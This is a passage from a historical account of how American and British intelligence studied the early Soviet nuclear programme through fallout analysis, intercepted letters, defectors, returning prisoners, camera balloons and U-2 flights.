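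In the middle of this, AFOAT-1 nearly lost its funds. A panel that the Research and Development Board had appointed in the spring recommended a budget for the new fiscal year $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed. The recommendation had reached the board by 16 September, and the board ordered the programme to stop spending. While the laboratories were still analysing the samples, the detection staff had to persuade the board's chairman, Karl Compton, to reverse the order.

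Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, then chaired a review of the evidence. His panel, which included Oppenheimer, agreed on 20 September that the samples were consistent with an atomic bomb. Truman received confirmation the next day, according to *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019). On 23 September officials met to discuss the announcement, and someone proposed waiting a few days for a fuller chemical analysis. Then they learned by telephone that a rumour of the test had reached the wire services. Truman announced the test that day without explaining how he knew about it.

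Moscow had not known that the Americans had a detection system. Burr notes that Moscow later learned from its spies at the British embassy in Washington how the system worked.

### Dating the debris

Chemists could work out when the bomb had exploded because every radioactive isotope decays at its own fixed rate. Suppose a sample contains two fission products, and the first decays faster than the second. The ratio of their radioactivity then falls steadily:

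R(t) = R₀ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

Here R₀ is the ratio at the moment of the explosion, t is the time since then, and λ is each isotope's decay constant, which equals 0.693 divided by its half-life. Solving for time gives:

t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Molybdenum and barium, two of the elements Tracerlab found, can illustrate how debris is dated. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days and barium-140 one of 12.75 days, so their decay constants are 0.252 and 0.054 per day. A bomb makes roughly equal numbers of atoms of each, but the molybdenum decays faster, so it starts out about 4.64 times as radioactive. If a chemist measures a radioactivity ratio of 0.78 (an invented figure), the age of the debris is ln(4.64 / 0.78) divided by the difference between the decay constants, 0.198 per day, which gives 9.0 days. A measurement made on 7 September would then date the explosion to 29 August.

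If the starting ratio, R₀, is wrong by 10 per cent, the calculated date moves by about half a day. The fireball can also change the ratio, because elements condense at different temperatures and may end up on different particles. Scientists had already encountered this problem at Trinity, the first American test. According to *Weapons Radiochemistry* (2021), a Los Alamos history of the subject, they chose isotopes that had not passed through a gaseous stage and compared several of them to catch anomalies. Tracerlab likewise calculated a separate "birthday" for each isotope.

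If different isotopes in the debris gave the same formation date, the debris probably came from a bomb, which makes all its fission products at once. A reactor makes them over months, during which the short-lived ones decay while the long-lived ones accumulate, so the starting ratio depends on how long the reactor has been running. *Deciphering the measured ratios of Iodine-131 to Cesium-137 at the Fukushima reactors* (Matsui, 2011) discusses this difficulty for the 2011 accident in Japan. An analyst who mistook reactor debris for bomb debris would get different ages from different isotopes.

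It is less clear how precisely the Americans dated the explosion. Invention & Technology credits Tracerlab with a time of midnight GMT on 29 August, which was only an hour off. But in the official papers, AFOAT-1 gave a range of 27 to 30 August, and Vandenberg, by then head of the Air Force, gave 26 to 29 August. Gordin writes that the Americans settled on 27 August and believed it until the mid-1950s. They would hardly have done so if they had trusted Tracerlab's time, so its accuracy was probably luck.

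### Wind, rain and plutonium

Meteorologists traced the winds backwards to find where the debris had come from. They started from the place, height and time at which each sample had been collected, then followed the air mass back, step by step, to the range of dates the chemists had given for the explosion.

Analysts had no reliable wind measurements for the first few days of the journey, when the cloud was over Soviet territory. They used the geostrophic wind, a theoretical wind calculated from differences in air pressure and the rotation of the Earth, which can be wrong by 25 per cent in either direction. The first filter had picked up its debris roughly 5,500 kilometres from the test site, so an error of that size along the whole path would misplace the explosion by some 1,400 kilometres. Bush's panel could say only that the source lay in Asia between 35 and 170 degrees east, a band about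 9,700 kilometres wide at the latitude of the actual site.

The Navy had some of the best samples. Early in 1948 scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington noticed that readings from a radiation counter on their roof rose whenever it rained, because rain washes particles out of the air. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) describes how the scientists turned this into Project Rain Barrel. They used a method from the city waterworks, adding aluminium sulphate to water to form flakes that drag fine particles to the bottom. In the Virgin Islands they reduced 2,500 gallons of rainwater from cisterns to five gallons of sludge and found fission products from the Sandstone tests in it. In July 1948 they found none in pond water from Alaska, and took this as evidence that the Soviet Union had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years.

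By April 1949 the Naval Research Laboratory had clean aluminium roofs in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, each about 93 square metres, that drained rainwater into tanks. Rain fell at Kodiak as debris from the first Soviet nuclear test passed over. Sludge from the rainwater gave tens of thousands of counts a minute, while a piece of aircraft filter from the Air Force gave only a few. The Navy scientists dated the explosion to "probably not earlier than 24 August".

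Friedman and colleagues point out that they had asked for $80,000 for a network when AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its flights. The comparison is probably a little unfair, because the larger figure seems to be AFOAT-1's whole research request, which covered several methods. Aircraft could also search for a cloud, while rooftop collection worked only if one passed overhead. But having two independent sets of samples made the conclusion much harder to dispute.

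An accident at a Soviet reactor might also have released fission products, so the analysts examined the mixture. Splitting plutonium produces several times as much silver and certain other elements as splitting uranium-235. The debris also contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. On 19 September AFOAT-1 reported that the device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy shell around the core. The Trinity and Nagasaki bombs had the same basic design.

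Navy chemists later separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rain, so little that it gave about ten counts a minute. A colleague identified it from the length of the tracks its radiation left in photographic emulsion. After Los Alamos had purified the sample, a chemist at the University of California found that its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident. Neutrons in an explosion turn some of the plutonium-239 into heavier and lighter isotopes, an effect the Trinity scientists had looked for in 1945.

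Modern laboratories can also tell a reactor from a bomb by looking for caesium-134, which builds up in a reactor that runs for a long time, while a bomb makes hardly any. Scientists in North Carolina found both caesium-134 and caesium-137 on their filters in 2011 and concluded from the ratio that the source was a reactor (*Measurement of airborne fission products in Chapel Hill, NC, USA*, 2011).

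### What air sampling could not find

AFOAT-1 had done very well, but only after the event. Its filters had given no warning that a test was coming. Nor did the debris contain any clue to where the Soviet Union had made the plutonium, and Chelyabinsk-40 had been running for more than a year without the flights revealing it. (AFOAT-1's later sampling for krypton-85, a gas that escapes when plants extract plutonium, addressed output instead.)

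Analysts first located the test by acoustic detection, a method Oppenheimer's committee had refused to fund. The committee had been right, however, that debris was the best proof of a test. In September 1949 analysts searched the Army's acoustic records and the government's seismic ones and found nothing. When they went over the acoustic records again, they noticed weak signals at two stations. These placed the explosion within about 160 kilometres, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and timed it to within about ten minutes. They also suggested a yield of about 20 kilotons, equal to 20,000 tons of TNT. Seismic evidence later helped to pin down the site.

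Nearly nine years later the coverage still had large gaps. A working group reporting to the President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) warned that the system, which was designed to watch the Soviet Union, might miss an explosion of several hundred kilotons, and possibly even a megaton (a million tons of TNT), in a region far from its stations. The group also thought that positive identification still required debris, and that collecting it might mean flying over Soviet or Chinese territory.

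### Reading Soviet bomb designs

Debris became the main American source on Soviet bomb design in the 1950s and early 1960s. Bukharin explains that analysts could interpret it by comparing it with debris from American tests. Because they knew how the American bombs worked, they could estimate the materials, yield and efficiency of Soviet ones.

The debris of the first Soviet test showed how closely the bomb resembled the American design. Invention & Technology's argument that this revealed massive espionage is probably hindsight, because analysts were still dismissive of Soviet spying as late as July 1950. Two countries could also choose plutonium and a uranium tamper for the same technical reasons.

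The test of August 1953, which the Americans called Joe 4, was harder to analyze. Soviet leaders had just announced that they had the hydrogen bomb, and the explosion was about 400 kilotons. The physicists Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi studied the debris at length with colleagues at Los Alamos. They worked out that the bomb had alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a fusion fuel, and that ordinary high explosive had compressed it. It had only one stage, which limited its power.

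The first American two-stage bomb, code-named Mike and exploded in 1952, used X-rays from a fission bomb at one end to compress a separate mass of fusion fuel. Mike produced so many neutrons that some uranium atoms absorbed 17 of them in succession and turned into elements nobody had seen before. According to one explanation, the analysts recognised Joe 4 as a simpler device because its debris contained no such heavy isotopes.

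De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, suggests another way to recognise a two-stage bomb. If the fission bomb sat right beside the fusion fuel, neutrons would destroy at least nine-tenths of its plutonium. Any large amount of original plutonium in the debris therefore shows that the two parts were separate. Most plutonium in such debris is new, made from the bomb's uranium by way of neptunium-239, so chemists have to measure the neptunium within a few weeks, before it decays, and subtract the plutonium it accounts for.

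De Geer tried this on a Chinese test of November 1976. The debris contained 6.46 atoms of plutonium-239 for every atom of zirconium-95, a common fission product. The bomb's uranium accounted for 5.40 of those plutonium atoms, and the remaining 1.06, about 16 per cent, came from the fission bomb. That remainder has a margin of error of 0.38, so the result is fairly convincing but not precise.

Soviet scientists studied American fallout too. De Geer thinks that debris probably helped the hydrogen bomb spread from one country to the next, but there is evidence against this in the Soviet case. In 1955, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues wrote a secret report on the American tests of 1954, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, which they called the first systematic study of those American bombs. If so, Soviet scientists had made no comparable study of Mike.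 They had also already hit on the two-stage idea during 1954.

The last big series of Soviet atmospheric tests gave American analysts more material than they could handle. The Soviet Union exploded 44 devices in the autumn of 1961, including one of 58 megatons, and 66 between August and December 1962. In January 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, a panel under Bethe, judged that several of the 1961 megaton bombs repeated designs from 1958, while the debris of three others looked markedly different. More than half of the small bombs from which debris had been collected showed signs of boosting, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

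Analysts could even identify failed tests from their debris. In August 1963 the NSAM 205 Committee, an official group assessing the military significance of the Soviet tests, concluded that five small explosions in 1962 had probably been failed hydrogen bombs or, in one or two cases, mock-ups. The samples contained too much lithium-6, a component of fusion fuel, for ordinary fission weapons.

The method had limits even with this much debris. On 23 December 1962 the Soviet Union exploded three devices within half an hour, the first two two minutes apart. Bethe's panel could not separate their debris or their sound waves, according to its report attached to *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense* (1963). It knew only that their combined yield was probably no more than a few tens of kilotons. The panel also could not tell what weapon any of the new devices was meant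 for. American analysts withdrew three suspected low-yield tests of July 1962 because they were no longer sure that the explosions had been nuclear.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. An explosion sealed under rock releases little or no debris, so the Americans lost their best evidence on new Soviet warheads. The National Intelligence Estimate of May 1965 said that its judgements on Soviet weapon technology rested "almost entirely" on tests up to 1962 and on extrapolation from them. Some underground tests leaked. Sweden, which had monitored the air since the mid-1950s, kept filters running on the ground and on fighter aircraft largely to catch such leaks. But Soviet engineers gradually became better at containing the gas, and air sampling eventually stopped being useful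 for monitoring Soviet tests.

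## Letters, defectors and returning prisoners, 1949 to 1957

Where air sampling could not locate a plant, American and British intelligence depended on people who had lived or worked nearby, most of them German. The scientists who had gone east in 1945 and 1946 were still writing home, prisoners of war were returning in large numbers, and a few Soviet officials had defected.

### Gossip, weather and railway timetables

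The US Army Security Agency intercepted most of the scientists' letters, and British analysts compared them in detail to prepare for the scientists' return. According to Lowenhaupt, the analysts wanted to know who belonged to which group so that they could recruit good informants from each.

Analysts worked out who was in von Ardenne's group at Sukhumi from family news in letters, which the censors left in though they cut the letters heavily. Seven people wrote about a small child who had died after playing with matches. Two of the seven also mentioned an outbreak of scarlet fever, and so did a Frau Schrottke, who therefore probably lived in the same place. According to another letter, the Bernhardts had visited the Schrottkes on Saturday and the Schrottkes had returned the visit on Sunday, so the analysts added the Bernhardts to the group.

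By 1951 Western intelligence had identified seven groups of German scientists in the Soviet Union and knew where five of the groups were. It had not found the reactor physicists under Heinz Pose or the biophysicists under Hans Born, who had left Elektrostal.

The Born group's letters were so heavily censored that much of what remained was about the weather. British analysts took a day whose weather a known member of the group had described, and marked every part of the Soviet Union where that day's weather charts matched the description. They repeated this for about a dozen such days and laid the maps over one another. Only one area appeared on all of them, a stretch of the Urals reaching some 160 to 320 kilometres north and south of Sverdlovsk. The group seemed very slightly more likely to be in the northern part.

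If each day's weather had matched a random third of the country, twelve overlaid maps would have narrowed the search to one part in 531,441 (3¹²), or about 41 square kilometres out of 22 million. The real overlap was far larger because neighbouring places usually have similar weather, so each new map removed less than the one before.

The analysts tried to narrow down the location using a letter from a man named Rintelen, who had travelled from Sukhumi to join the group. He had spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow. He left that evening and on 12 December reached the "next large town" to his destination. The following evening he took a train for five hours, and on 14 December he arrived after a two-hour bus ride. The analysts searched the timetables for a route that would have forced him to wait a day in the large town, which they thought was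 either Perm or Sverdlovsk.

| Route | Timetable | The analysts' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Perm to Kizel, in the northern Urals | Left at 16:20, took five hours | Two of the three possible trains from Moscow reached Perm in the morning, so he could have gone on the same day |
| Perm to the Nizhny Tagil area | Left at 11:50, arrived near midnight | He could have gone on the same day |
| Sverdlovsk to various places | Five trains left after 18:00 | The trains from Moscow arrived by 17:02, so he had no need to wait |
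| Sverdlovsk to Kamyshlov | Left at 13:00 and 15:25, took five hours | He would have had to wait, but Kamyshlov is well east of the hills |
| Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym | Left at 14:20, took five hours | He would have had to wait, and Kyshtym is in the hills |

That left Kyshtym, and the bus ride put the group some 30 to 50 kilometres from the town. Lowenhaupt explains that a midwinter journey from about 14:30 to 19:30 might well have felt like an evening one. (Soviet timetables normally used Moscow time, two hours behind Sverdlovsk, which would make the journey later still by local clocks.)

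The analysts' weakest step was ruling out Kizel. The third train from Moscow reached Perm in the evening, and a passenger on it would have had to wait until 16:20 the next day for the Kizel train, which fits Rintelen's letter rather well. The analysts rejected Kizel by assuming that he would have chosen a faster connection, although his escorts may have chosen for him. But they also preferred Kyshtym because they already associated the area with the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, and a group studying the effects of radiation would naturally work near a reactor.

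They were right. The group was at Sungul, where the laboratory later became part of the warhead design centre Chelyabinsk-70. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) places Sungul about 32 kilometres north-east of Chelyabinsk-40.

Analysts found Pose's group in much the same way. Its members lived two and a half hours from Moscow by train, swam in a river and complained that the trains back from Moscow did not "fit well". A market town was half an hour away by bus. About ten places were the right distance from Moscow, but only Obnino station, south-west of the city, matched the other details. Its one morning train left at 07:50, and the trains back left Moscow at 13:00, 14:40 and 16:30, so a day trip meant five hours of travel for at most about six hours in the city. In August 1953 Western attachés photographed the site from the railway, and photo-interpreters measured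 a chimney about 64 metres high, of the kind reactors usually needed. The following year the Soviet government announced that the world's first nuclear power station was running there, at Obninsk.

By then most of the scientists were using a box number at Sukhumi, and only the postmarks showed that they were there. Verena Weber confirmed the location in a letter to her aunt about the eclipse of 30 June 1954. She wrote that the moon had covered 97 per cent of the sun, between half past four and half past six. The US Naval Observatory calculated slightly more than 97 per cent for Sukhumi, from 16:23 to 18:35. The share of the sun covered depends on the observer's distance from the track of the total eclipse, and the time depends on the position along that track. Weber's rounded times were too imprecise to locate Sukhumi on their own, but they were a good check on the postmarks.

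### Gong, Icarus and the nickel mesh

In 1949 a Soviet scientist whom the CIA nicknamed "Gong" defected. Two years earlier he had worked on porous metal membranes for gaseous diffusion, a problem for which the authorities had offered a prize of 100,000 roubles. He had also visited a secret laboratory in west Moscow and talked to its deputy director, the physicist Isaak Kikoin. Analysts already knew of a "Colonel K. K. Kikoin" who had recruited Hertz in Berlin in 1945. They now realised that the colonel ran Soviet research on gaseous diffusion.

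Part of Gong's story could be checked against papers on "skeleton catalysts" that his former superior, Dmitri Petrov, had published in 1947 and 1948. The catalysts were made by the method Gong had described for the membranes, and their pores were about the right size for separating uranium. Russian sources also support the story of the prize, at least in outline. Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) describes a secret competition to design a membrane that began in early 1946 and attracted 15 organisations.

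Gong thought he had visited Special Laboratory No. 3, but in 1952 British analysts concluded from the accounts of a border-crosser and several former prisoners that No. 3 was in a southern suburb. The Biographic Register, an office that kept files on foreign individuals, worked out which laboratory he had visited by rearranging the 1951 Moscow telephone book by number and street address. A 1944 newspaper clipping gave an address in west Moscow for "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences". Several hundred people, including Kurchatov, Kikoin and the physicist Georgy Flerov, shared the three telephone numbers at that address. Gong had therefore visited Laboratory No. 2, the main Soviet institute for both reactors and enrichment.

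A second defector, "Icarus", came over in 1950. He was a colonel in the security police who had handled supplies for the atomic programme, first in Moscow and then at Wismut, the Soviet uranium mining company in East Germany. Icarus corrected the garbled names in the analysts' files. The "Cedenko" who had handled the scientists' mail in Berlin, for example, was Lieutenant Colonel Sidenko. Icarus also reported that a man named Panin ran a warehouse for the programme at Post Box 200, Moscow.

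With the right spelling of his name, analysts could trace Sidenko to New York, where he had apparently worked for the Soviet trade mission from December 1946 to June 1948. He and his colleagues had bought about three million dollars' worth of goods that seemed to be for the atomic programme. One colleague tried to buy helium leak detectors of a type used in American enrichment plants. Another was interested in finely woven wire mesh "for electronic equipment".

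The CIA also investigated the programme's Berlin office, which had a separate section for special purchases. In 1952 and 1953 CIA agents found that this section was arranging to supply several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year. They traced at least one shipment by air from the manufacturer in East Germany to Panin's warehouse, which established that the mesh was for the programme. Its specifications and quantity showed that it was for the porous barriers in a gaseous diffusion plant, because an atomic programme could need so much of it only for that purpose.

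According to Oleynikov, the mesh had 10,000 holes per square centimetre. With holes about a tenth of a millimetre apart, it was far too coarse to separate uranium isotopes and served only as a support. A group at Sukhumi under the chemist Peter Thiessen had developed a way to coat it with fine nickel powder and bake it, and the uranium gas passed through the tiny gaps between the grains. Soviet industry could not yet draw nickel wire finely enough for the mesh, so the Soviet Union bought it abroad, and these purchases could reveal the plant.

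But the mesh did not reveal the plant's location or output. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957*, a National Intelligence Estimate issued in February 1954, still listed enrichment capacity among "the most serious gaps" in what analysts knew about the programme. They had several possible figures for Soviet uranium-235 production and used an average to estimate the weapons stockpile. To estimate capacity from the mesh, they would have needed to know at least how much of it the factory wasted and how well the finished barriers performed, but the people who knew about the barriers were still in the Soviet Union.

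### Questioning the returnees

Between 1947 and 1956 the US Air Force interviewed more than 300,000 former prisoners in the American zone of Germany, under a programme called Wringer. The surviving reports fill 1,350 boxes, according to the Library of Congress's *The WRINGER Collection*. The Air Force ran a similar programme in Japan.

The British questioned prisoners on a large scale in their zone in the late 1940s, and a small team of specialists interviewed those with scientific or technical knowledge. Elkes (2008), reviewing a book by the historian Paul Maddrell, reports that prisoners' accounts located some 100 chemical factories and 80 other installations. One was Shikhany on the Volga, the main Soviet range for testing chemical weapons.

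Western services also questioned émigrés and refugees. After the Hungarian revolution of 1956, US Army intelligence interviewed a Hungarian officer who had seen two secret Soviet films of nuclear tests that July. The films showed troops in gas masks and protective capes advancing towards the explosion site along paths that bulldozers had scraped clean. A Hungarian in the audience asked when his army would get atomic weapons, and a Soviet officer replied that it would get them in due time.

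Intelligence officers gave the scientists more individual attention. Under the code name Dragon, the British worked to identify German scientists in the Soviet Union and find out when they would return. Under Dragon Return, British and American officers secretly encouraged those who had gone back to East Germany to defect. Burr dates Dragon to the late 1940s, but Lowenhaupt writes that it began in 1951, when the analysts extended their study of the atomic scientists' mail to all German scientists in the Soviet Union. Maddrell's Cambridge thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, counts about 3,000 deported scientists, engineers and technicians who came home between 1949 and 1958.

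By 1951 the Soviet authorities had moved many hundreds of prisoners from scientific projects to "cooling-off camps", where they did ordinary factory work. Analysts followed them from camp to camp through their changing postal addresses. The prisoners who had worked with the atomic scientists returned first and began to arrive in mid-1954. One of them, von Maydell, knew technical details of the mesh-backed barrier and confirmed that the Soviet diffusion plant had used it since 1950.

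Several others knew that German scientists had visited the plant, but they had heard of it only as "Kefirstadt", after kefir, a fermented milk drink. The analysts guessed that it was Sverdlovsk-44 or Sverdlovsk-45. They thought Sverdlovsk-45 more likely because the Russians had built a large power station there after the war.

The scientists returned in the spring of 1955. Hertz, von Ardenne and Vollmer did not respond to Western approaches, but many of their staff did, and Riehl defected once he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. Lowenhaupt also lists Pose and the physicist Max Steenbeck among those who refused that April. He was writing twelve years later and probably misremembered, because the CIA assessment *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* states that both were still in the Soviet Union after 1955.

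The returning scientists identified Kefirstadt as Sverdlovsk-44. In October 1948, according to Oleynikov, the first diffusion plant was producing nothing, mostly because of corrosion, and the managers sent for Hertz, Thiessen and the physicist Heinz Barwich. Nobody told the three men what the place was called, and the name Kefirstadt came from the kefir they were given every day for more than a month. The identification left analysts without an explanation for Sverdlovsk-45. They supposed its power station supplied Sverdlovsk-44, since the Soviet technical press mentioned a new transmission line running south.

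The interrogators also noticed that the Germans' mathematical theory of gaseous diffusion was strangely easy to follow. Someone compared it with Klaus Fuchs's wartime papers and found that the Germans had got the theory from those papers.

Some of the scientists who stayed in East Germany were still worth approaching. In 1957 American nuclear experts and a naval intelligence officer had dinner with Barwich at a conference in Amsterdam. Barwich had promised the Russians to keep quiet about enrichment, so his hosts had to change the subject when it came up. Maddrell's *The Scientist Who Came in from the Cold* shows that Barwich did spy for the CIA in the early 1960s, at an international research institute near Moscow. He defected in 1964.

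### What each informant could know

Prisoners who had laid bricks or dug foundations could usually describe the site and its surroundings, but they rarely knew what a plant was for. In 1948, former prisoners told Western interrogators about the two institutes they had helped to build near Sukhumi, and others outlined the area of Chelyabinsk-40. Even in 1957, an informant who described an underground plant at Krasnoyarsk-26 could offer only a rumour that it was atomic. Some travellers carried evidence without knowing it, such as a tailor's fur hat from Tomsk.

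A technician such as von Maydell knew one process very well but might not know where the Russians used it. Senior scientists could explain how several processes fitted together and judge the quality of Soviet work, but guards accompanied them whenever they left their compounds, and they knew little about the country outside.

Analysts got the most from these accounts by combining them. Members of the Born group had separated radioactive elements from a liquid they called "soup", which arrived in steel canisters. They knew nothing of a reactor nearby but remembered that the soup came from a place called Teche. Analysts found Teche among the villages that had disappeared from the official Soviet list of administrative centres in 1950, and it lay inside the area former prisoners had outlined. This combined evidence showed that the soup was waste from Chelyabinsk-40.

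Missile analysts checked witnesses' accounts against old photographs. In October 1954 five Germans drew a detailed sketch of the launching area at Kapustin Yar, the Soviet missile range near the Volga, which they had seen in the autumn of 1947. The British then made a mosaic from German aerial photographs taken in 1942, and analysts compared it with the sketch to place the engine test stand, the launching platform and the railway lines. The result was a good map of the range as it had looked seven years earlier. The CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) acknowledges that in October 1954 the American agencies had no firm intelligence on the capabilities of any specific Soviet missile.

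Witnesses were often wrong about dates. One informant was working at a soda plant in Kazakhstan when he felt a sudden pressure on his ears and the ground began to shake. Outside, the air seemed to be "tearing up", and he saw the upper third of a huge fireball above the south-western horizon. He later heard that several people had died. He had also felt the pressure waves of earlier tests but had not realised what they were. He dated the explosion to 8 December 1955, and a State Department official wrote on the report that "we know of no such shot". Burr thinks the man had experienced the test of 22 November 1955, a 1.6-megaton explosion and the first Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb. Despite the wrong date, he could describe effects on the ground that distant instruments had not recorded.

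Soviet compartmentalization was a harder problem for analysts than the returnees' faulty memories. *Contributions of German Scientists* explains that the Russians assigned the same general projects to parallel research groups, one with Germans and one without. The Germans' results went to the Soviet group, but hardly anything came back. At Obninsk, the Germans worked on cooling reactors with liquid metal and never learned the outcome. Analysts could sometimes follow up such leads in the open literature. In 1955, Soviet scientists presented research on liquid-metal cooling at an international conference. They did not name the institute, but the methods matched what the Germans had described.

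More often the CIA had no way to find out what happened next. It credited Vollmer's group with a heavy-water plant at Norilsk, in the far north, and believed the plant had raised Soviet output so much that the Russians were considering two very large heavy-water reactors. According to Oleynikov, however, the plant used ammonia from coke production, and impurities in the ammonia made the equipment fill with foam. The plant was expensive and unreliable, and the authorities ordered its closure in 1962. Vollmer had gone to Norilsk to help fix it and could have told the CIA about the trouble, but he was one of those who did not defect.

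The gas centrifuge is a more serious case. Steenbeck's group at Sukhumi had developed a light centrifuge by 1948, and in 1952 the Russians moved the project to a factory in Leningrad. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, who ran the group's experiments, worked there with Soviet colleagues until the Russians sent him to a transition camp in Kiev for two years. The first prototype centrifuge plant opened at Sverdlovsk-44 in 1957, after he had gone home. In 1967 Lowenhaupt still wrote that the Russians had never used the Sukhumi centrifuge work for enrichment. The returnees had described an experiment accurately, but the cooling-off period had kept them from learning how the Russians developed it.

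The returning Germans could report almost nothing about weapon design. According to his memoirs, von Ardenne persuaded Beria in August 1945 to let the Germans work on enrichment while the Russians built the bomb, because he feared that anyone who made the weapon would never be allowed to go home. Such memoirs can be self-serving, but the CIA also found that employing Germans elsewhere freed Soviet scientists for sensitive work such as weapons. The closest the Sukhumi groups came to bomb design was probably a seminar at which Flerov discussed how pure the plutonium had to be to stop a bomb from going off too early. The CIA had indications that one scientist in Moscow, Josef Schintlmeister, might have worked on related problems, but it could not assess what he had done.

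The assessment's judgement of the Germans' importance also needs some caution, because it rests entirely on what they and their Austrian colleagues told interrogators. It concludes that they accelerated every part of Soviet nuclear research and brought uranium metal production forward by six to twelve months in 1946. Oleynikov, who could use Russian records, agrees that they sped up the programme. But he thinks the roughly 300 tons of uranium compounds that Soviet teams seized in Germany may have mattered more than any of the people.

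### Maddrell's case for the Germans

Maddrell gives these sources a much larger place in Cold War history than they usually receive. His thesis calls the Germans "the missing link between Ultra and the U-2", the wartime reading of German codes and the spy planes of the late 1950s. Between the two, Soviet codes were secure, agents inside the Soviet Union were scarce, and flights over it were risky and rare. *Spying on Science* (Maddrell 2006) ranks mass interrogation in West Germany and spying in East Germany as the most important source on Soviet military science and weapons until 1956, and a key one until 1961.

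Elkes admires the book but describes the material from defectors as "much of it mundane and some of it important". That is fair, but it is a weak objection, because analysts expected to discard most of what they heard in hundreds of thousands of interviews. The estimates of 1954 and 1955 are a better test. They support Maddrell on the location of plants and laboratories, where no other source of the time did nearly as well, but not on current capability. The American agencies still had only meagre evidence on enrichment, and for specific missiles they relied partly on their own experience and on guesses about what the Russians would need. Bomb debris was a far better source on warhead design than any interview.

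Maddrell also argues that the intelligence helped to stabilise the Cold War by showing that Soviet military science was behind the West's. He acknowledges that the returnees' expert assessments were out of date. This weakens his argument, because information from a scientist removed from secret work in 1952 could make the Soviet Union look more backward in 1955 than it was, as the centrifuge case shows.

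Many of the places that Germans had located became targets for reconnaissance flights, especially by the U-2. Lowenhaupt, who had to interpret the results, thought nobody could have understood the U-2's photographs of the Soviet enrichment and uranium metal plants without the Germans' information.

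## Balloons and U-2 flights over Siberia and the Urals, 1955 to 1960

Returnees had told Western analysts roughly where many secret plants were, but seldom how large the plants had become. Aerial photographs could show that. In July 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2, a light aircraft that cruised at more than 21 kilometres, over the Soviet Union, out of reach of the fighters of the time. Its cameras could also photograph to the sides, but the best pictures, taken straight down, covered a strip only five miles (8 kilometres) wide. Analysts therefore had to know where a site was before a U-2 could photograph it well. Intelligence officers call this cueing, which means using one source to decide where to aim another that covers less ground.

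Lowenhaupt prepared the nuclear targets for the most important series of flights, in August 1957. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, he wrote that the CIA wanted flights over Siberia because it knew so little about the region, but that this also made the flights hard to aim. The U-2 made 23 deep flights over the Soviet Union before a missile brought down the aircraft on the 24th. Even if each flight had photographed a strip 4,800 kilometres long, which is a generous estimate, the strips would have covered only about 4 per cent of the country.

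Lowenhaupt had wanted such photographs since the first Soviet test. He had been impressed by the accuracy of a wartime estimate of the Jáchymov uranium mines' output, which was based on aerial photographs taken a year apart. In 1949 he persuaded the Air Force member of the interagency atomic intelligence committee to propose flying a B-25, a twin-engined wartime bomber, over the Urals. It would take off from Iran, cross the Soviet Union and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, refused permission on 30 December.

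### Camera balloons

The US Air Force tried balloons before the U-2 was ready. It had been developing the idea since 1946 and had launched more than 500 test balloons by the middle of 1954, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the project. In the operation, code-named Genetrix, plastic balloons carried cameras east on the wind at an average altitude of about 14 kilometres. President Eisenhower approved it on 27 December 1955, and the launches began two weeks later.

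In its internal history of the U-2, the CIA (1992) counts 516 balloons launched and 46 payloads recovered. Four of the recovered cameras had malfunctioned and eight had taken pictures of no value, so 34 payloads were useful, about one for every fifteen launches. StratoCat, a website on the history of ballooning, gives 44 recovered and 40 useful, which is still fewer than one in ten launches.

StratoCat estimates that the successful balloons photographed about 2.9 million square kilometres of the Soviet Union and China, over three times the generous figure for the U-2's best strips. But nobody could choose where they went, and the wind carried many too far south, over the Black Sea and the Chinese deserts, while the most important targets were farther north. StratoCat lists only one significant discovery, the atomic site at Krasnoyarsk-26, photographed by a balloon that was found in the Aleutian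 Islands in early 1957.

Genetrix also helped the U-2 program. By tracking the balloons, radar operators obtained the best record yet of high-altitude winds over the Soviet Union. A steel bar in the rigging happened to resonate with the pulses of one type of Soviet radar, which allowed Western listening stations to locate radars they had not known about. Even pictures of empty forest became useful later, because interpreters could compare them with new photographs to see what had been built.

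The Soviet government protested and displayed captured balloons and cameras in Moscow. Eisenhower stopped the launches in February 1956 because he thought the irritation they caused was justified and outweighed their benefit. In 1958 he allowed a small second attempt with higher-flying balloons after being assured that the Russians would hardly notice them. He had forbidden the Air Force to fit timers that would bring the cameras down, but it fitted them anyway, set to 400 hours. Bad weather delayed the launch for three days, a technician forgot to reset the timers, and one of the balloons came down in Poland.

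### Getting permission to fly

The CIA had also assured Eisenhower that Soviet radar would probably miss the U-2, or at most detect it occasionally. In May 1956 the agency's own Office of Scientific Intelligence concluded instead that the CIA should assume detection, although it doubted that Soviet radar could track the aircraft consistently. Soviet operators tracked the first flights that July, and Moscow sent a protest with details of the routes.

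From then on Eisenhower rationed the flights. He approved each one himself and sometimes crossed out part of the route on the map in pencil. Welzenbach and Galyean (1987), in *Those Daring Young Men and Their Ultra-High-Flying Machines*, count only 17 deep flights by September 1957, seven of them that August.

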